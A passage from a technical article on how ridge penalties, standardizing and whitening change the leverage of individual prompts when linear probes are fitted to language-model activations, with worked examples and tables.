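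Holstege and colleagues use this change of variables in the other direction, starting with a ridge probe on raw activations and rewriting its penalty in terms of weights on whitened features. This divides each squared weight by the variance along its direction. In the two-prompt example, suppose a one-standard-deviation difference along a feature must change the probe's score by 1. This takes a raw weight of about 0.1 on the first feature and about 1 on the second, so the penalty is 100 times as large for the second.

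Hoaglin and Welsch's wooden-beam example shows how much a change of units can affect leverage in real data. The leverages below come from ridge least-squares fits on specific gravity and moisture, and include 0.1 from the intercept.

| Units of specific gravity | λ | Beam 1 | Beam 3 | Beam 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 0.418 | 0.417 | 0.604 |
| As recorded | 1 | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.216 |
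| Multiplied by 1,000 | 1 | 0.365 | 0.417 | 0.533 |
| As recorded | 100 | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
| Multiplied by 1,000 | 100 | 0.115 | 0.413 | 0.197 |

In the recorded units, a penalty of λ = 1 drops beam 4 from first place to fourth, behind beams 1, 3 and 5. Specific gravity varies so little in those units that the penalty almost entirely suppresses it, and beam 4 is unusual only in its combination of specific gravity and moisture. With specific gravity multiplied by 1,000, the same penalty leaves beam 4 in first place. Raising the penalty to λ = 100 in the rescaled units drops beam 4 to fifth and puts beam 3 first, because the penalty now suppresses moisture.

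### Heavy penalties rank prompts by distance

When λ is much larger than every s_j², the surviving proportion along each direction is approximately s_j²/λ. The leverage formula becomes

h_i(λ) ≈ 1/n + Σ_j (u_ij s_j)²/λ = 1/n + ‖x_i‖²/λ.

Since X is centred, ‖x_i‖² is the squared distance of prompt i from the mean activation. This is Euclidean distance in the coordinates the team chose, not adjusted for how much the activations vary in each direction. In the two-prompt example the squared distances are 900 and 16, so A's leverage above the intercept's share approaches about 56 times B's.

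For the beams, the limiting order in each set of units is the order of distances in the previous section.

A moderate penalty falls between the two extremes. It ranks prompts roughly by Mahalanobis distance within the directions where s_j² is well above λ, while directions where s_j² is well below λ contribute roughly the prompt's squared distance along them, divided by λ. El Alaoui and Mahoney describe the surviving proportions as a "soft projection", which smoothly selects the high-variance directions instead of keeping some and dropping the rest.

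### With more features than prompts, scale determines the whole ranking

When d is at least n and the activations are in general position, the unpenalized leverages are all 1. A ridge penalty gives the prompts different leverages, but the formula shows that the differences depend only on where the prompts' activations lie relative to high- and low-variance directions.

In this case the centred activations span n − 1 directions, and each prompt's fractions u_ij² sum to exactly 1 − 1/n. No prompt has a larger total than any other. What differs is how the total is spread over the directions, and

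1 − h_i(λ) = Σ_j u_ij² · λ/(s_j² + λ).

A prompt ranks high if more of its total comes from high-variance directions than from low-variance ones. If all the s_j² were equal, every prompt would have the same leverage at every λ.

If a ridge probe has no intercept and is fitted to activations that are all at right angles to each other, a prompt whose activation has length L has leverage L²/(L² + λ). At λ = 100, an activation of length 10 has a leverage of 0.5 and one of length 20 has a leverage of 0.8. Ranking prompts by leverage is therefore the same as ranking them by activation length. Real activations are not at right angles, but an auditor should expect a similar ranking from a ridge probe fitted to a few hundred raw activations with thousands of features. Very long activations will tend to rank highest whether or not the probe has learned anything unusual from them.

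### The logistic version

For a logistic probe, the formula also needs the weights w_i. Let x̃ = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i be the weighted mean activation, and apply the singular value decomposition to the matrix whose rows are √w_i (x_i − x̃). The ridge leverage is then

h_i(λ) = w_i/Σ_l w_l + Σ_j u_ij² · s_j²/(s_j² + λ),

where the s_j and u_ij now belong to the weighted matrix.

The weights make the same λ shrink leverage more than it does in least squares. If every fitted probability is near ½, every w_i is about 0.25 and each s_j² is about a quarter of its least-squares value. Prompts A and B would then swap ranks in leverage at λ ≈ 20 instead of 79. Roughly, a direction keeps half its leverage when the variance along it is λ/(n w̄), where w̄ is a typical weight. With 500 prompts, λ = 1 and fitted probabilities near ½, this variance is 0.008, or a standard deviation of 0.09. If the fitted probabilities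 are instead near 0.99 or 0.01, w̄ is about 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.45.

But the weights w_i depend on the fit, which the penalty changes. A heavier penalty shrinks the probe's weights β, which moves the fitted probabilities towards the overall proportion of prompts labelled 1. Probabilities that had been close to 0 or 1 become less extreme, so w_i rises for those prompts. Raising λ therefore lowers leverage, as in least squares, but also raises it for prompts whose w_i had been close to zero.

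The increase can outweigh the opposing effect, as in the earlier example of four separable prompts with feature values −2, −1, 1 and 2 and labels 0, 0, 1 and 1.

| λ | Slope of the probe | Leverage of each inner prompt | Leverage of each outer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.95 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

As λ goes from 0.01 to 1, the leverage of each outer prompt rises from 0.04 to 0.36. Steece's result that leverage only falls as λ increases holds for least squares, but not for a logistic probe whose weights w_i are recalculated at each new fit. The inner prompts have the highest leverage under the lightest penalty because their predicted probabilities are closest to 0.5, but the outer prompts have the highest leverage under heavier penalties because they are farther from the mean.

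As the penalty λ grows, every fitted probability tends to p̄, the proportion of prompts labelled 1. The prompts' weights therefore become equal, and leverage tends to 1/n + p̄(1 − p̄)‖x_i‖²/λ. The ranking is by distance from the mean in the chosen coordinates, as it is for least squares.

Rescaling the features of a ridge logistic probe changes the penalty matrix from λI to λ(RRᵀ)⁻¹. Refitting with the new penalty changes the predicted probabilities and therefore W, so leverages computed with the new penalty matrix and the old W will be wrong.

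### Light penalties concentrate leverage on support vectors

At the other extreme, as λ shrinks towards zero on prompts whose classes are perfectly separable, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2003 result of Rosset and others that this direction tends to that of the max-margin classifier. This is the probe with the shortest weight vector that gives every prompt with label 1 a score of at least 1 and every prompt with label 0 a score of at most −1. Prompts that score exactly 1 or −1 are its support vectors.

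The leverages in this limit follow from the condition Xᵀ(y − p) = λβ. Write the ridge weights as approximately tβ*, where β* is the max-margin weight vector and t grows as λ shrinks. The vector β* is a sum of the support vectors, with coefficients α_i for those labelled 1 and −α_i for those labelled 0, where each α_i is positive in the ordinary case. Matching the two sides of the condition gives each support vector a residual of size about λtα_i. When a residual is tiny, the weight w_i is almost equal to its size, so for a support vector

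w_i/λ ≈ tα_i,

which grows without limit. For a prompt that scores 1 + δ on the correct side instead of 1, the residual is smaller by a factor of about e^(−tδ), so w_i/λ tends to zero.

Dividing every weight and the penalty by λ leaves the leverages unchanged. The penalty strength becomes 1, the support vectors' weights grow without limit, and the other prompts' weights shrink to zero. In effect, the leverage calculation becomes an unpenalized fit to the support vectors alone. If their activations, each with a 1 added for the intercept, are linearly independent, then in the limit every support vector has a leverage of 1 and every other prompt has a leverage of 0. If they are not independent, the support vectors' leverages sum to the largest number of these extended activations that are linearly independent.

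As λ shrinks, the leverages in the four-prompt table approach this limit, with the prompts at −1 and 1 as support vectors. They approach it slowly because t grows only like the logarithm of 1/λ. Even at λ = 0.000001, each inner prompt has a leverage of 0.96.

Scaling can determine which prompts are the support vectors. For example, suppose four prompts with two features lie at (1, 3) and (3, 1) with label 1, and at (−1, −3) and (−3, −1) with label 0. The intercept is zero by symmetry, and the max-margin direction runs from the origin to the nearest point on the line segment joining the two prompts labelled 1.

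| Features | Support vectors | Limiting leverage of (1, 3) and (−1, −3) | Limiting leverage of (3, 1) and (−3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All four prompts | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| First feature multiplied by 10 | (1, 3) and (−1, −3) | 1 | 0 |
| Second feature multiplied by 10 | (3, 1) and (−3, −1) | 0 | 1 |

The table names each prompt by its original coordinates. When the first feature is ten times larger, the probe separates the classes mainly along that feature. The prompts at (1, 3) and (−1, −3) are closest to the boundary in that direction and have all the leverage. Enlarging the second feature instead reverses this completely, even though the prompts, labels and λ are the same.

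This limit can be relevant even when the penalty doesn't look small. If every feature has a standard deviation of about 10, then λ = 1 has the same effect as λ = 0.01 on features with a standard deviation of about 1. A default ridge probe on large activations with more features than prompts can therefore be close to a max-margin classifier. Every prompt may even be a support vector, in which case all the leverages tend to 1 and again give no ranking.

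### Which outliers does a ridge penalty downweight?

Steece concluded that ridge regression reduces the influence of outlying feature values. Ozkale, Lemeshow and Sturdivant (2018), in *Logistic regression diagnostics in ridge regression*, similarly reported that ridge logistic regression downweights unusual observations. They proposed statistics for finding such observations in data where some features are nearly linear combinations of others, and tried them on a numerical example and in two simulation studies.

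This conclusion is incomplete when the features have unequal scales, as the two-prompt example shows. Both prompts are outliers, but at λ = 100 the penalty halves B's leverage and barely changes A's. Excluding the intercept, A's share of the total leverage rises from 4.5% to 6.0%, while B's falls from 8% to 5.4%. A team screening for prompts with unusually high ridge leverage would see A become more prominent as it raised λ.

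A direction can have low variance because two features almost duplicate each other, the situation Ozkale and colleagues set out to address, or because a feature is recorded in large units, which makes its values small. The same s_j² enters the formula in both cases. If the second feature in the example had been recorded in units 100 times smaller, B would be at (0, 400) and its leverage at λ = 100 would still be 0.16, so the penalty would hardly have reduced it.

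Ariffin and Midi (2018), in *Weighted high leverage collinear robust ridge estimator in logistic regression model*, doubt that an ordinary ridge penalty is enough even for the collinear case. They say that high-leverage points and collinearity often occur together in logistic regression, and that methods that deal with each separately don't work well when both are present. They propose a ridge estimator with robust weighting.

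An auditor who lists high-leverage prompts may also miss an outlier that the penalty has downweighted. The example code for ridge regression in R Documentation sets the cut-off at twice the mean leverage. In the two-prompt example at λ = 10,000, that cut-off is 0.030, counting the intercept. A's leverage is above it at 0.055, but B's is 0.012, which is below the average leverage even though B is four standard deviations from the mean. B's low leverage is correct for this fitted probe, because B's label has little effect on its predictions. But B is not a typical prompt, and its label could have more effect if the team later lowered λ.

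Raising λ is also an inefficient way to protect a probe from outliers like A. A λ of about 1,100 reduces A's leverage by a tenth and B's by more than nine-tenths.

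## How standardizing each feature changes leverage

On raw features with a ridge penalty of λ = 100, prompt A has higher leverage than prompt B, because B stands out along the low-variance feature. Standardizing gives both features the same variance, so B again has higher leverage than A. If a feature is constant except for a slight difference in one prompt, standardizing can also give that prompt almost the maximum leverage.

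### The penalty on standardized features

Let σ_j be the standard deviation of feature j over the prompts, computed with n in the denominator. Standardizing multiplies feature j by 1/σ_j, so by the change of variables in the previous section, a ridge probe on standardized features makes the same predictions as a probe on the raw features with the penalty

(λ/2) Σ σ_j² β_j².

After standardizing, the penalty on a given weight is 100 times as large for an original feature with a standard deviation of 10 as for one with a standard deviation of 1, which exactly offsets the larger feature's advantage under the ordinary penalty. *Adaptive penalization in high-dimensional regression and classification with external covariates* (2018) likewise describes standardizing as equivalent to giving each feature its own penalty factor.

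For least squares, write z_i for the vector of prompt i's z-scores (its standardized features) and K for the correlation matrix of the features. The leverage is

h_i(λ) = 1/n + z_iᵀ(nK + λI)⁻¹z_i.

If the features are uncorrelated, K is the identity and prompt i has leverage 1/n + ‖z_i‖²/(n + λ), where the 1/n comes from the intercept. Without the penalty, the second term would be ‖z_i‖²/n. The penalty scales that term by n/(n + λ) for every prompt, so it can't change how the prompts rank by leverage.

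Prompt A has z-scores of (3, 0) and prompt B has (0, 4). With n = 100 and λ = 100, the penalty halves both leverages, to 0.045 for A and 0.08 for B. B has the same leverage as it did on raw features because its feature already had a standard deviation of 1.

The ranking stays the same only because these two features are uncorrelated. In the wooden-beam data, specific gravity and moisture have a correlation of −0.61. Standardizing makes the units of specific gravity irrelevant, and at λ = 1 beam 4 still has the highest leverage, 0.502. Above λ ≈ 4.5, however, beam 3 has the highest leverage, because the penalty still suppresses the low-variance combination of features that makes beam 4 unusual. Whitening, covered in the next section, also removes this effect.

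The equivalent penalty is the same for a logistic probe, but the shrinkage is only approximately uniform. The curvature along each feature depends on its variance weighted by w_i, whereas σ_j weights all prompts equally. If the probe classifies prompts with extreme values of a feature most confidently, the feature's weighted variance is below 1 after standardizing, and the penalty removes more of its leverage.

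### When a few coordinates have most of the variance

GPT-2's activations are an extreme example of unequal variances. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) finds that one of GPT-2's 768 coordinates has 41% of the variance. If the other 767 shared the rest equally, that coordinate would have about 530 times the variance of any other. A ridge penalty on raw activations could then remove nearly all the leverage along the other coordinates while barely reducing it along this one.

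How concentrated the variance is differs among newer models and among layers within a model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counts how many principal directions are needed to explain 50% to 90% of the variance. In the middle layers of models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two are enough. In models such as Llama-3-8B, whose largest activations reach only 30 to 40, it takes hundreds at every depth. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) also finds that Qwen models concentrate their variance at the middle layer and spread it out at the final one. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly variance is spread over principal directions in eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and finds that evenness dips in the middle layers of all eight. Researchers often take probe activations from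 those layers.

A coordinate can have huge values but little variance across prompts. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded a peak of 696,320 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, in an activation whose median absolute value was 31. But according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), values like this occur at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. If every prompt's activation contains the same huge value, centring removes it. Something similar may apply to the last-layer "outlier dimensions" in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), which have extreme values for most inputs.

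A coordinate's variance becomes large when only some of the activations contain the huge value. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at the last token of 5 prompts and 0 at the last token of the other 495. Its standard deviation is about 99, and before standardizing it gives each of the five prompts a leverage of about 0.2 under any moderate penalty. Standardizing hardly helps, because the five prompts still have z-scores of about 10. At λ = 100, each keeps a leverage of about 0.17 from this coordinate. Reading every activation from a comparable token is a better remedy.

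Several published measurements pool activations from many token positions, while a probe uses one activation per prompt. A team should therefore calculate σ_j on its own fitting set before assuming its activations have this problem.

The next example shows how standardizing changes the ranking when one feature has a much larger variance than the others. It has 500 prompts and 101 uncorrelated features. One feature has a standard deviation of 20, and the other 100 each have a standard deviation of 1. Prompt C is 5 standard deviations from the mean on the high-variance feature and 1 on each of the others. Prompt D is 1 standard deviation from the mean on the high-variance feature and 1.2 on each of the others. The typical prompt is 1 standard deviation from the mean on every feature. The leverages exclude the intercept's contribution of 0.002.

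| Fit | Prompt C | Prompt D | Typical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.250 | 0.290 | 0.202 |
| Raw features, λ = 2,000 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Standardized features, λ = 2,000 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.040 |

On raw features, C keeps nearly all the leverage that comes from the large feature and has more than twice the leverage of a typical prompt. After standardizing, D has more leverage than C because it is slightly unusual on a hundred ordinary features.

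This shift is stronger with thousands of features. Under a heavy penalty on standardized features, prompts rank by the sum of their squared z-scores, which is about 4,000 for a typical prompt with 4,000 features. Moving one coordinate from one to five standard deviations adds only 24 to that sum, while moving every coordinate 2% farther from its mean adds about 160. An auditor looking for prompts with extreme values in one coordinate would do better to examine that coordinate directly.

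There is evidence that variance is a poor guide to which coordinates matter to the model. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that keeping only the eight highest-variance directions in GPT-2's middle blocks retained about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that just one to three coordinates often dominated similarity measures even though they were not the most important to the model's behaviour, and that standardizing corrected the problem.

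Standardizing can discard useful information too. *Adaptive penalization in high-dimensional regression and classification with external covariates* describes measurements in which the high-variance features contain the signal and the low-variance ones are mostly technical noise. A ridge penalty on the raw features would then rightly shrink the high-variance features least. Standardizing still seems the better default unless a team has a reason to expect this pattern in its activations.

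### Do high-variance features dominate the penalty or escape it?

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that most earlier work fitted probes to raw activations. The paper instead standardizes activations to make the optimization better conditioned and layers easier to compare. Other recent papers justify standardizing by how it affects the ridge penalty, but they give conflicting descriptions of that effect.

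Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, fit a logistic probe that detects when a response isn't supported by its source documents. They say that without z-scoring, the high-variance dimensions are "effectively underregularized". Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, fit probes that distinguish short-term from long-term choices. They say that without scaling, high-variance dimensions "dominate the penalty".

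We can check both claims with two uncorrelated features that have standard deviations of 10 and 1 and are equally correlated with the label. With n = 100 prompts, ridge regression multiplies each feature's least-squares weight by nσ_j²/(nσ_j² + λ).

| λ | Weight kept, high-variance feature | Weight kept, low-variance feature | High-variance feature's share of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1% |
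| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 96% |

The claim by Rathmayr and colleagues holds at every λ because the high-variance feature always keeps more of its weight, and prompts that stand out along it therefore keep more of their leverage.

The other claim, that high-variance features dominate the penalty, is false for light and moderate penalties. The high-variance feature needs only a small weight, so it accounts for very little of the penalty. Above λ = 1,000 (n times the product of the two standard deviations), it accounts for most of the penalty because ridge has shrunk the other weight almost to zero. Ridge restrains high-variance features the least, even when they dominate the penalty.

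The table also shows why Gao and colleagues standardized before tuning λ. A λ large enough to halve the high-variance feature's weight removes 99% of the low-variance feature's weight, so no single λ suits both features until they are on the same scale. The mistake in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' explanation doesn't affect their probes, since they standardized the activations.

Even after standardizing, a ridge penalty can be too weak to change leverage much. When there are more features than prompts, the squared singular values s_j² of the standardized activations average about d, the number of features. So with 4,000 features, a least-squares ridge fit with λ = 1 will usually leave most leverages close to 1.

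Rathmayr and colleagues had more training responses (15,090) than features (up to 5,120), but their probes still overfitted without further control. They kept λ = 1 and reduced the standardized features to 512 principal directions. This limits the average leverage to 513/15,090, or 0.034, compared with as much as 0.34 for an unpenalized fit to all 5,120 dimensions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random unsupported response above a random supported one. Controlling the probe's capacity cut the gap between training and test AUROC from 0.087–0.202 to 0.009–0.013. Tuning the penalty on all the dimensions worked about as well as the projection.

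### Features that are almost constant

Suppose a feature has the same value for every prompt but one. That prompt's z-score is √(n − 1), the largest possible in a set of n prompts. With 500 prompts, the z-score is 22.3 whether the prompt differs by 1,000 or by 0.001.

Without a penalty, a prompt that is the only one to differ on a feature has a leverage of exactly 1, because the probe can use that feature's weight to fit the prompt's label. A ridge penalty on raw features prevents this when the difference is small. If the prompt differs by 0.001 and λ = 1, the feature adds only about a millionth to the prompt's leverage. Standardizing removes this protection by rescaling the small difference. If the feature is uncorrelated with the others, it then adds (n − 1)/(n + λ) in least squares, which is 0.996 at λ = 1 and 0.83 at λ = 100.

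One such feature among thousands has a smaller effect, adding 499 to a sum of squared z-scores that is typically about 4,000 for 4,000 features. But eight such features with their outlier on the same prompt would roughly double that sum. Such overlap is most likely with features that are zero for most inputs, such as those from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express activations as many rarely active features.

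Near-constant features can also distort the probe's direction. Many teams convert the weights back to raw coordinates by dividing each one by σ_j. Gao and colleagues do this and then scale the result to unit length, as do Wang, Xiong and Shu in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026). Gao and colleagues use the direction to steer models, adding it to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the example, σ_j is about 0.000045, so dividing by it multiplies the weight by about 22,000. Even if the standardized weight is small, the final direction may point almost entirely along a coordinate on which only one prompt differs.

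Gao and colleagues replace standard deviations of zero with 1. This handles features that are exactly constant, but not ones that vary slightly. The table compares other remedies when one of 500 prompts differs from the rest by 0.001 on a feature and λ = 100. Each entry is the leverage the feature gives that prompt. In the last column, the other 499 prompts also vary, with a standard deviation of one millionth.

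| Treatment of the feature | Others exactly constant | Others vary slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Left raw | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Standardized | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Standardized, with σ_j raised to at least 0.1 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Dropped | 0 | 0 |
| Robust scaling | below 0.0001 | 1.00 |

**A floor on the standard deviation** works in both cases. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) sets the floor at 1% of the largest feature standard deviation or 10⁻⁶, whichever is larger. The floor in the table is 0.1, assuming a largest standard deviation of 10.

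This rule can fail when one coordinate has a very large variance. If the largest standard deviation is 500, the floor is 5, and ordinary features with a standard deviation of 1 are scaled down to 0.2. The large coordinate still has 25 times their variance, so standardizing has only partly equalized the features. Setting the floor at 1% of the median standard deviation would avoid this.

**Dropping the feature** removes its leverage even from an unpenalized probe. A floor can't do this because raising σ_j is still an invertible rescaling. It is hard to decide which features to drop, though. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* drops a feature if its range is below 10⁻¹² times its largest absolute value (or below 10⁻¹² if that value is under 1). This test removes constant features but would keep the feature in the table. Dropping a feature also prevents the probe from using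 it if it varies more in deployment. But if the feature is kept and standardized without a floor, a new prompt that differs by 0.01 on it would have a z-score of about 224, which could outweigh the rest of the prompt's score.

**Robust scaling** subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. It can make this problem worse, even though it seems suited to data with outliers. An outlier increases a feature's standard deviation, which raises the standardized penalty on that feature and keeps the outlier's z-score at or below √(n − 1). The outlier barely changes the interquartile range, so neither limit applies under robust scaling. In the last column of the table, robust scaling gives the unusual prompt a value of about 740 instead of 22. When the feature has exactly the same value on all the other prompts, the interquartile range is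 zero and the software has to substitute another number. The values in the table are based on substituting 1, which leaves the feature in its raw units.

A floor is therefore the safest default, and dropping makes sense for features that a team has examined and found to contain only rounding error. If a prompt has high leverage because of a near-constant feature, a team can delete that prompt and refit the probe to see how much the prompt matters. The result depends on whether the team also recalculates σ_j, but only if the fit includes a penalty. In that case, recalculating without a floor scales the tiny variation among the remaining 499 prompts up to unit variance, and the refitted probe may use that noise to fit their labels.

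## How whitening changes leverage

Even on standardized features, a ridge penalty removes most of the leverage along low-variance combinations of correlated features, as it did for beam 4. Language-model activations have many correlated features. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) reports substantial covariance between features before whitening and almost none after.

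Whitened features all have unit variance and no correlations, so a ridge penalty shrinks every direction equally instead of shrinking low-variance directions most. When there are more prompts than features, the prompts therefore rank in the same order of leverage as in an unpenalized fit. When there are more features than prompts, whitening gives every prompt the same leverage.

### Why whitening restores the unpenalized ranking

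Suppose n is greater than d and the covariance matrix of the centred activations, Σ = XᵀX/n, has full rank. (As with standardizing, variances here have n in the denominator.) Whitening replaces each x_i by z_i = Rᵀx_i, where RᵀΣR = I. The whitened activations form the matrix Z = XR, which satisfies ZᵀZ = nI. For least squares, the ridge leverage of prompt i is then

h_i(λ) = 1/n + z_iᵀ(nI + λI)⁻¹z_i = 1/n + ‖z_i‖²/(n + λ).

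Setting λ = 0 gives ‖z_i‖² = n(h_i(0) − 1/n), and substituting this back gives

h_i(λ) − 1/n = (h_i(0) − 1/n)/(1 + λ/n).

Each prompt's leverage is the intercept's 1/n plus the rest of its unpenalized leverage, h_i(0) − 1/n, divided by 1 + λ/n. The penalty therefore can't change how prompts rank by leverage. The features' original units can't either, because h_i(0) doesn't depend on them. The effective degrees of freedom are 1 + d/(1 + λ/n).

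In the wooden-beam data (n = 10), beam 4 has an unpenalized leverage of 0.604. After whitening, its leverage is 0.558 at λ = 1 and 0.146 at λ = 100, the highest of the ten beams in both cases. How much leverage shrinks depends on the size of λ relative to n. With 500 whitened prompts, scikit-learn's default of λ = 1 lowers leverage by only 0.2%, and halving it requires λ = 500.

Under the change of variables from the ridge section, whitening gives (RRᵀ)⁻¹ = Σ, so a ridge penalty on whitened features is equivalent to a penalty of (λ/2) βᵀΣβ on the original weights. This penalty is λ/2 times the variance of the probe's scores over the prompts. Two probes whose scores have the same variance therefore receive the same penalty, whichever directions they use. Holstege and colleagues use the same identity to connect whitening with spectral decoupling, a method that penalizes the squared scores directly.

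This also means that the ridge penalty only rescales the weights of a whitened least-squares probe. The ridge weights are Zᵀy/(n + λ), which are the unpenalized weights Zᵀy/n multiplied by n/(n + λ). Every λ gives the same direction and ranks prompts in the same order, so tuning λ can't change AUROC on any test set. If the unpenalized probe has overfitted, a heavier penalty makes its scores less extreme but doesn't correct its direction.

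That direction, Zᵀy, is proportional to the difference between the two classes' mean whitened activations, because the whitened activations sum to zero. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for a whole population with balanced labels in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* Each prompt has equal weight in its class's mean, so the prompts with the longest whitened activations pull hardest on the probe.

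### PCA and ZCA whitening give the same leverage

Many different maps whiten the same data. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that each is equivalent to multiplying by Σ^(−½) and then applying a rotation or reflection. PCA whitening expresses the activations in their principal directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. ZCA whitening does the same and then rotates back to the original axes, which keeps the whitened features as close as possible to the originals.

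Ridge leverage depends on R only through RRᵀ, which is Σ⁻¹ for every whitening map. PCA, ZCA and Cholesky whitening therefore give the same ridge leverages and predictions, as do the two variants that Kessy and colleagues recommend, which standardize the features before whitening them. The choice of whitening map matters for a lasso probe, because the lasso penalty depends on the axes.

### A correlated example that standardizing can't repair

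Suppose a probe is fit to 100 prompts with two standardized features whose correlation is 0.9. The principal directions are the sum and the difference of the features, with s_j² of 190 and 10. Prompt C lies 4 units from the mean along the first direction, and prompt D lies 1.2 units from the mean along the second. The leverages below omit the intercept's contribution of 0.01.

| Fit | Prompt C | Prompt D |
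|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 16/190 = 0.084 | 1.44/10 = 0.144 |
| Standardized features, λ = 100 | 16/290 = 0.055 | 1.44/110 = 0.013 |
| Whitened features, λ = 100 | 0.042 | 0.072 |

C has a z-score of 2.8 on both features. D has z-scores of 0.85 and −0.85, so it is not unusual on either feature alone. But the features have a strong positive correlation, and D is 3.8 standard deviations from the mean along their difference, while C is 2.9 from the mean along their sum. On standardized features, C's leverage exceeds D's once the penalty λ passes about 7.8. By λ = 100, the penalty has removed about a third of C's leverage and more than 90% of D's.

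Standardizing again would change nothing, because both features already have unit variance. After whitening, a penalty of λ = 100 halves both unpenalized leverages, so D still has the higher leverage.

Whitening also changes how far each prompt can move the probe's direction. When the weights are converted back to standardized features, the deletion formula gives a shift proportional to Σ⁻¹x_i/(n + λ). At λ = 100, this vector has length 0.011 for C and 0.060 for D, so if both have the same left-out error, deleting D moves the weights more than five times as far as deleting C. Without whitening, the lengths at this λ are 0.014 for C and 0.011 for D, so deleting C moves the weights slightly farther.

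Whether D should have this much leverage depends on what the difference between the two features represents. If the difference is mostly measurement noise, it is better to suppress it, as ridge on standardized features did. A later section covers the evidence on whether low-variance directions help probes.

### The result is approximate for a logistic probe

Whitening equalizes the eigenvalues of XᵀX, but leverage in a logistic probe depends on XᵀWX, which gives less weight to prompts that the probe classifies confidently. If every weight w_i equals w, the two matrices are proportional and the least-squares argument still applies. The penalty then divides leverage beyond the intercept's share by 1 + λ/(nw), which is 1 + 4λ/n when all fitted probabilities are ½.

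With unequal weights, we can still bound how much the ranking changes. Let w_min and w_max be the smallest and largest weights, and let C_w be the covariance-like matrix Σ w_i(x_i − x̃)(x_i − x̃)ᵀ, where x̃ is the weighted mean activation. In every direction, XᵀX lies between C_w/w_max and C_w/w_min. The curvature matrix is C_w + (λ/n)XᵀX, so for a fixed set of weights the penalty divides each prompt's leverage (again excluding the intercept's share) by a factor between

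1 + λ/(n w_max) and 1 + λ/(n w_min).

With 500 prompts whose fitted probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the weights run from 0.09 to 0.25. At λ = 1, the factor lies between 1.008 and 1.022, so the penalty can reverse the leverage ranking of two prompts only if their leverages are within about 1.5% of each other. At λ = 100, the factor ranges from 1.8 to 3.2, and the penalty can reverse the ranking even when one prompt's leverage is nearly 1.8 times the other's.

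The bound compares leverages computed with the same weights, whereas refitting with a different penalty changes the weights too.

### With more features than prompts, every prompt is equally far from the rest

Probing studies often have fewer prompts than features. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 520 pairs of conversations to extract a direction that separates refusal from compliance, in models with 2,048 and 3,584 features. They compared it with a second direction using whitened cosine similarity. The 1,040 centred activations vary in at most 1,039 directions, so a covariance matrix estimated from them alone would have no inverse.

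Whitening is still possible within the directions that the data do span. *High dimensionality* (2019) explains that n observations can be rewritten in n − 1 new variables without losing information, and that Mahalanobis distances exist in those variables. If the activations are in general position, the whitened matrix is Z = √n U, where the n − 1 columns of U are orthonormal and each sums to zero. This fixes the Gram matrix, which holds the inner product of every pair of whitened prompts:

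ZZᵀ = n(I − 11ᵀ/n),

where 1 is a column of n ones. The matrix in brackets is the centring matrix, which subtracts the mean from any list of n numbers. Holstege and colleagues derive the same identity with n − 1 in place of the leading n, because they divide by n − 1 when computing the covariance.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the activations. Every whitened prompt has squared length n − 1, and every pair of prompts is √(2n) apart. For example, three prompts at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 0.1) form a long, thin triangle. Whitening turns this triangle, like any other, into an equilateral one with sides of 2.45. With 500 prompts, two near-duplicates end up 31.6 apart, the same distance as between a line of English prose and a page of source code.

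For least squares, every prompt therefore has the same ridge leverage,

h_i(λ) = 1/n + (n − 1)/(n + λ).

### Equal margins at every penalty strength

A whitened logistic probe in this setting also gives every prompt with the same label the same score. The condition at the minimum is Zᵀ(y − p) = λγ, where γ holds the weights on the whitened features. Multiplying both sides by Z, and using the fact that a free intercept makes the residuals sum to zero, gives

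n(y_i − p_i) = λ(score_i − b).

As a prompt's score rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution for each label. With balanced labels, the intercept is zero and the scores for the two labels are equal in size and opposite in sign. Every prompt then has the same margin, which is the distance of its score from zero on the correct side. Holstege and colleagues prove this for the max-margin limit, and the argument here extends it to every λ.

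Equal margins also make all the weights w_i equal, so the formula for equal weights holds exactly. The table gives the results for 500 prompts with balanced labels and at least 499 features.

| λ | Fitted probability of each prompt's own label | Logistic leverage of every prompt | Least-squares leverage of every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
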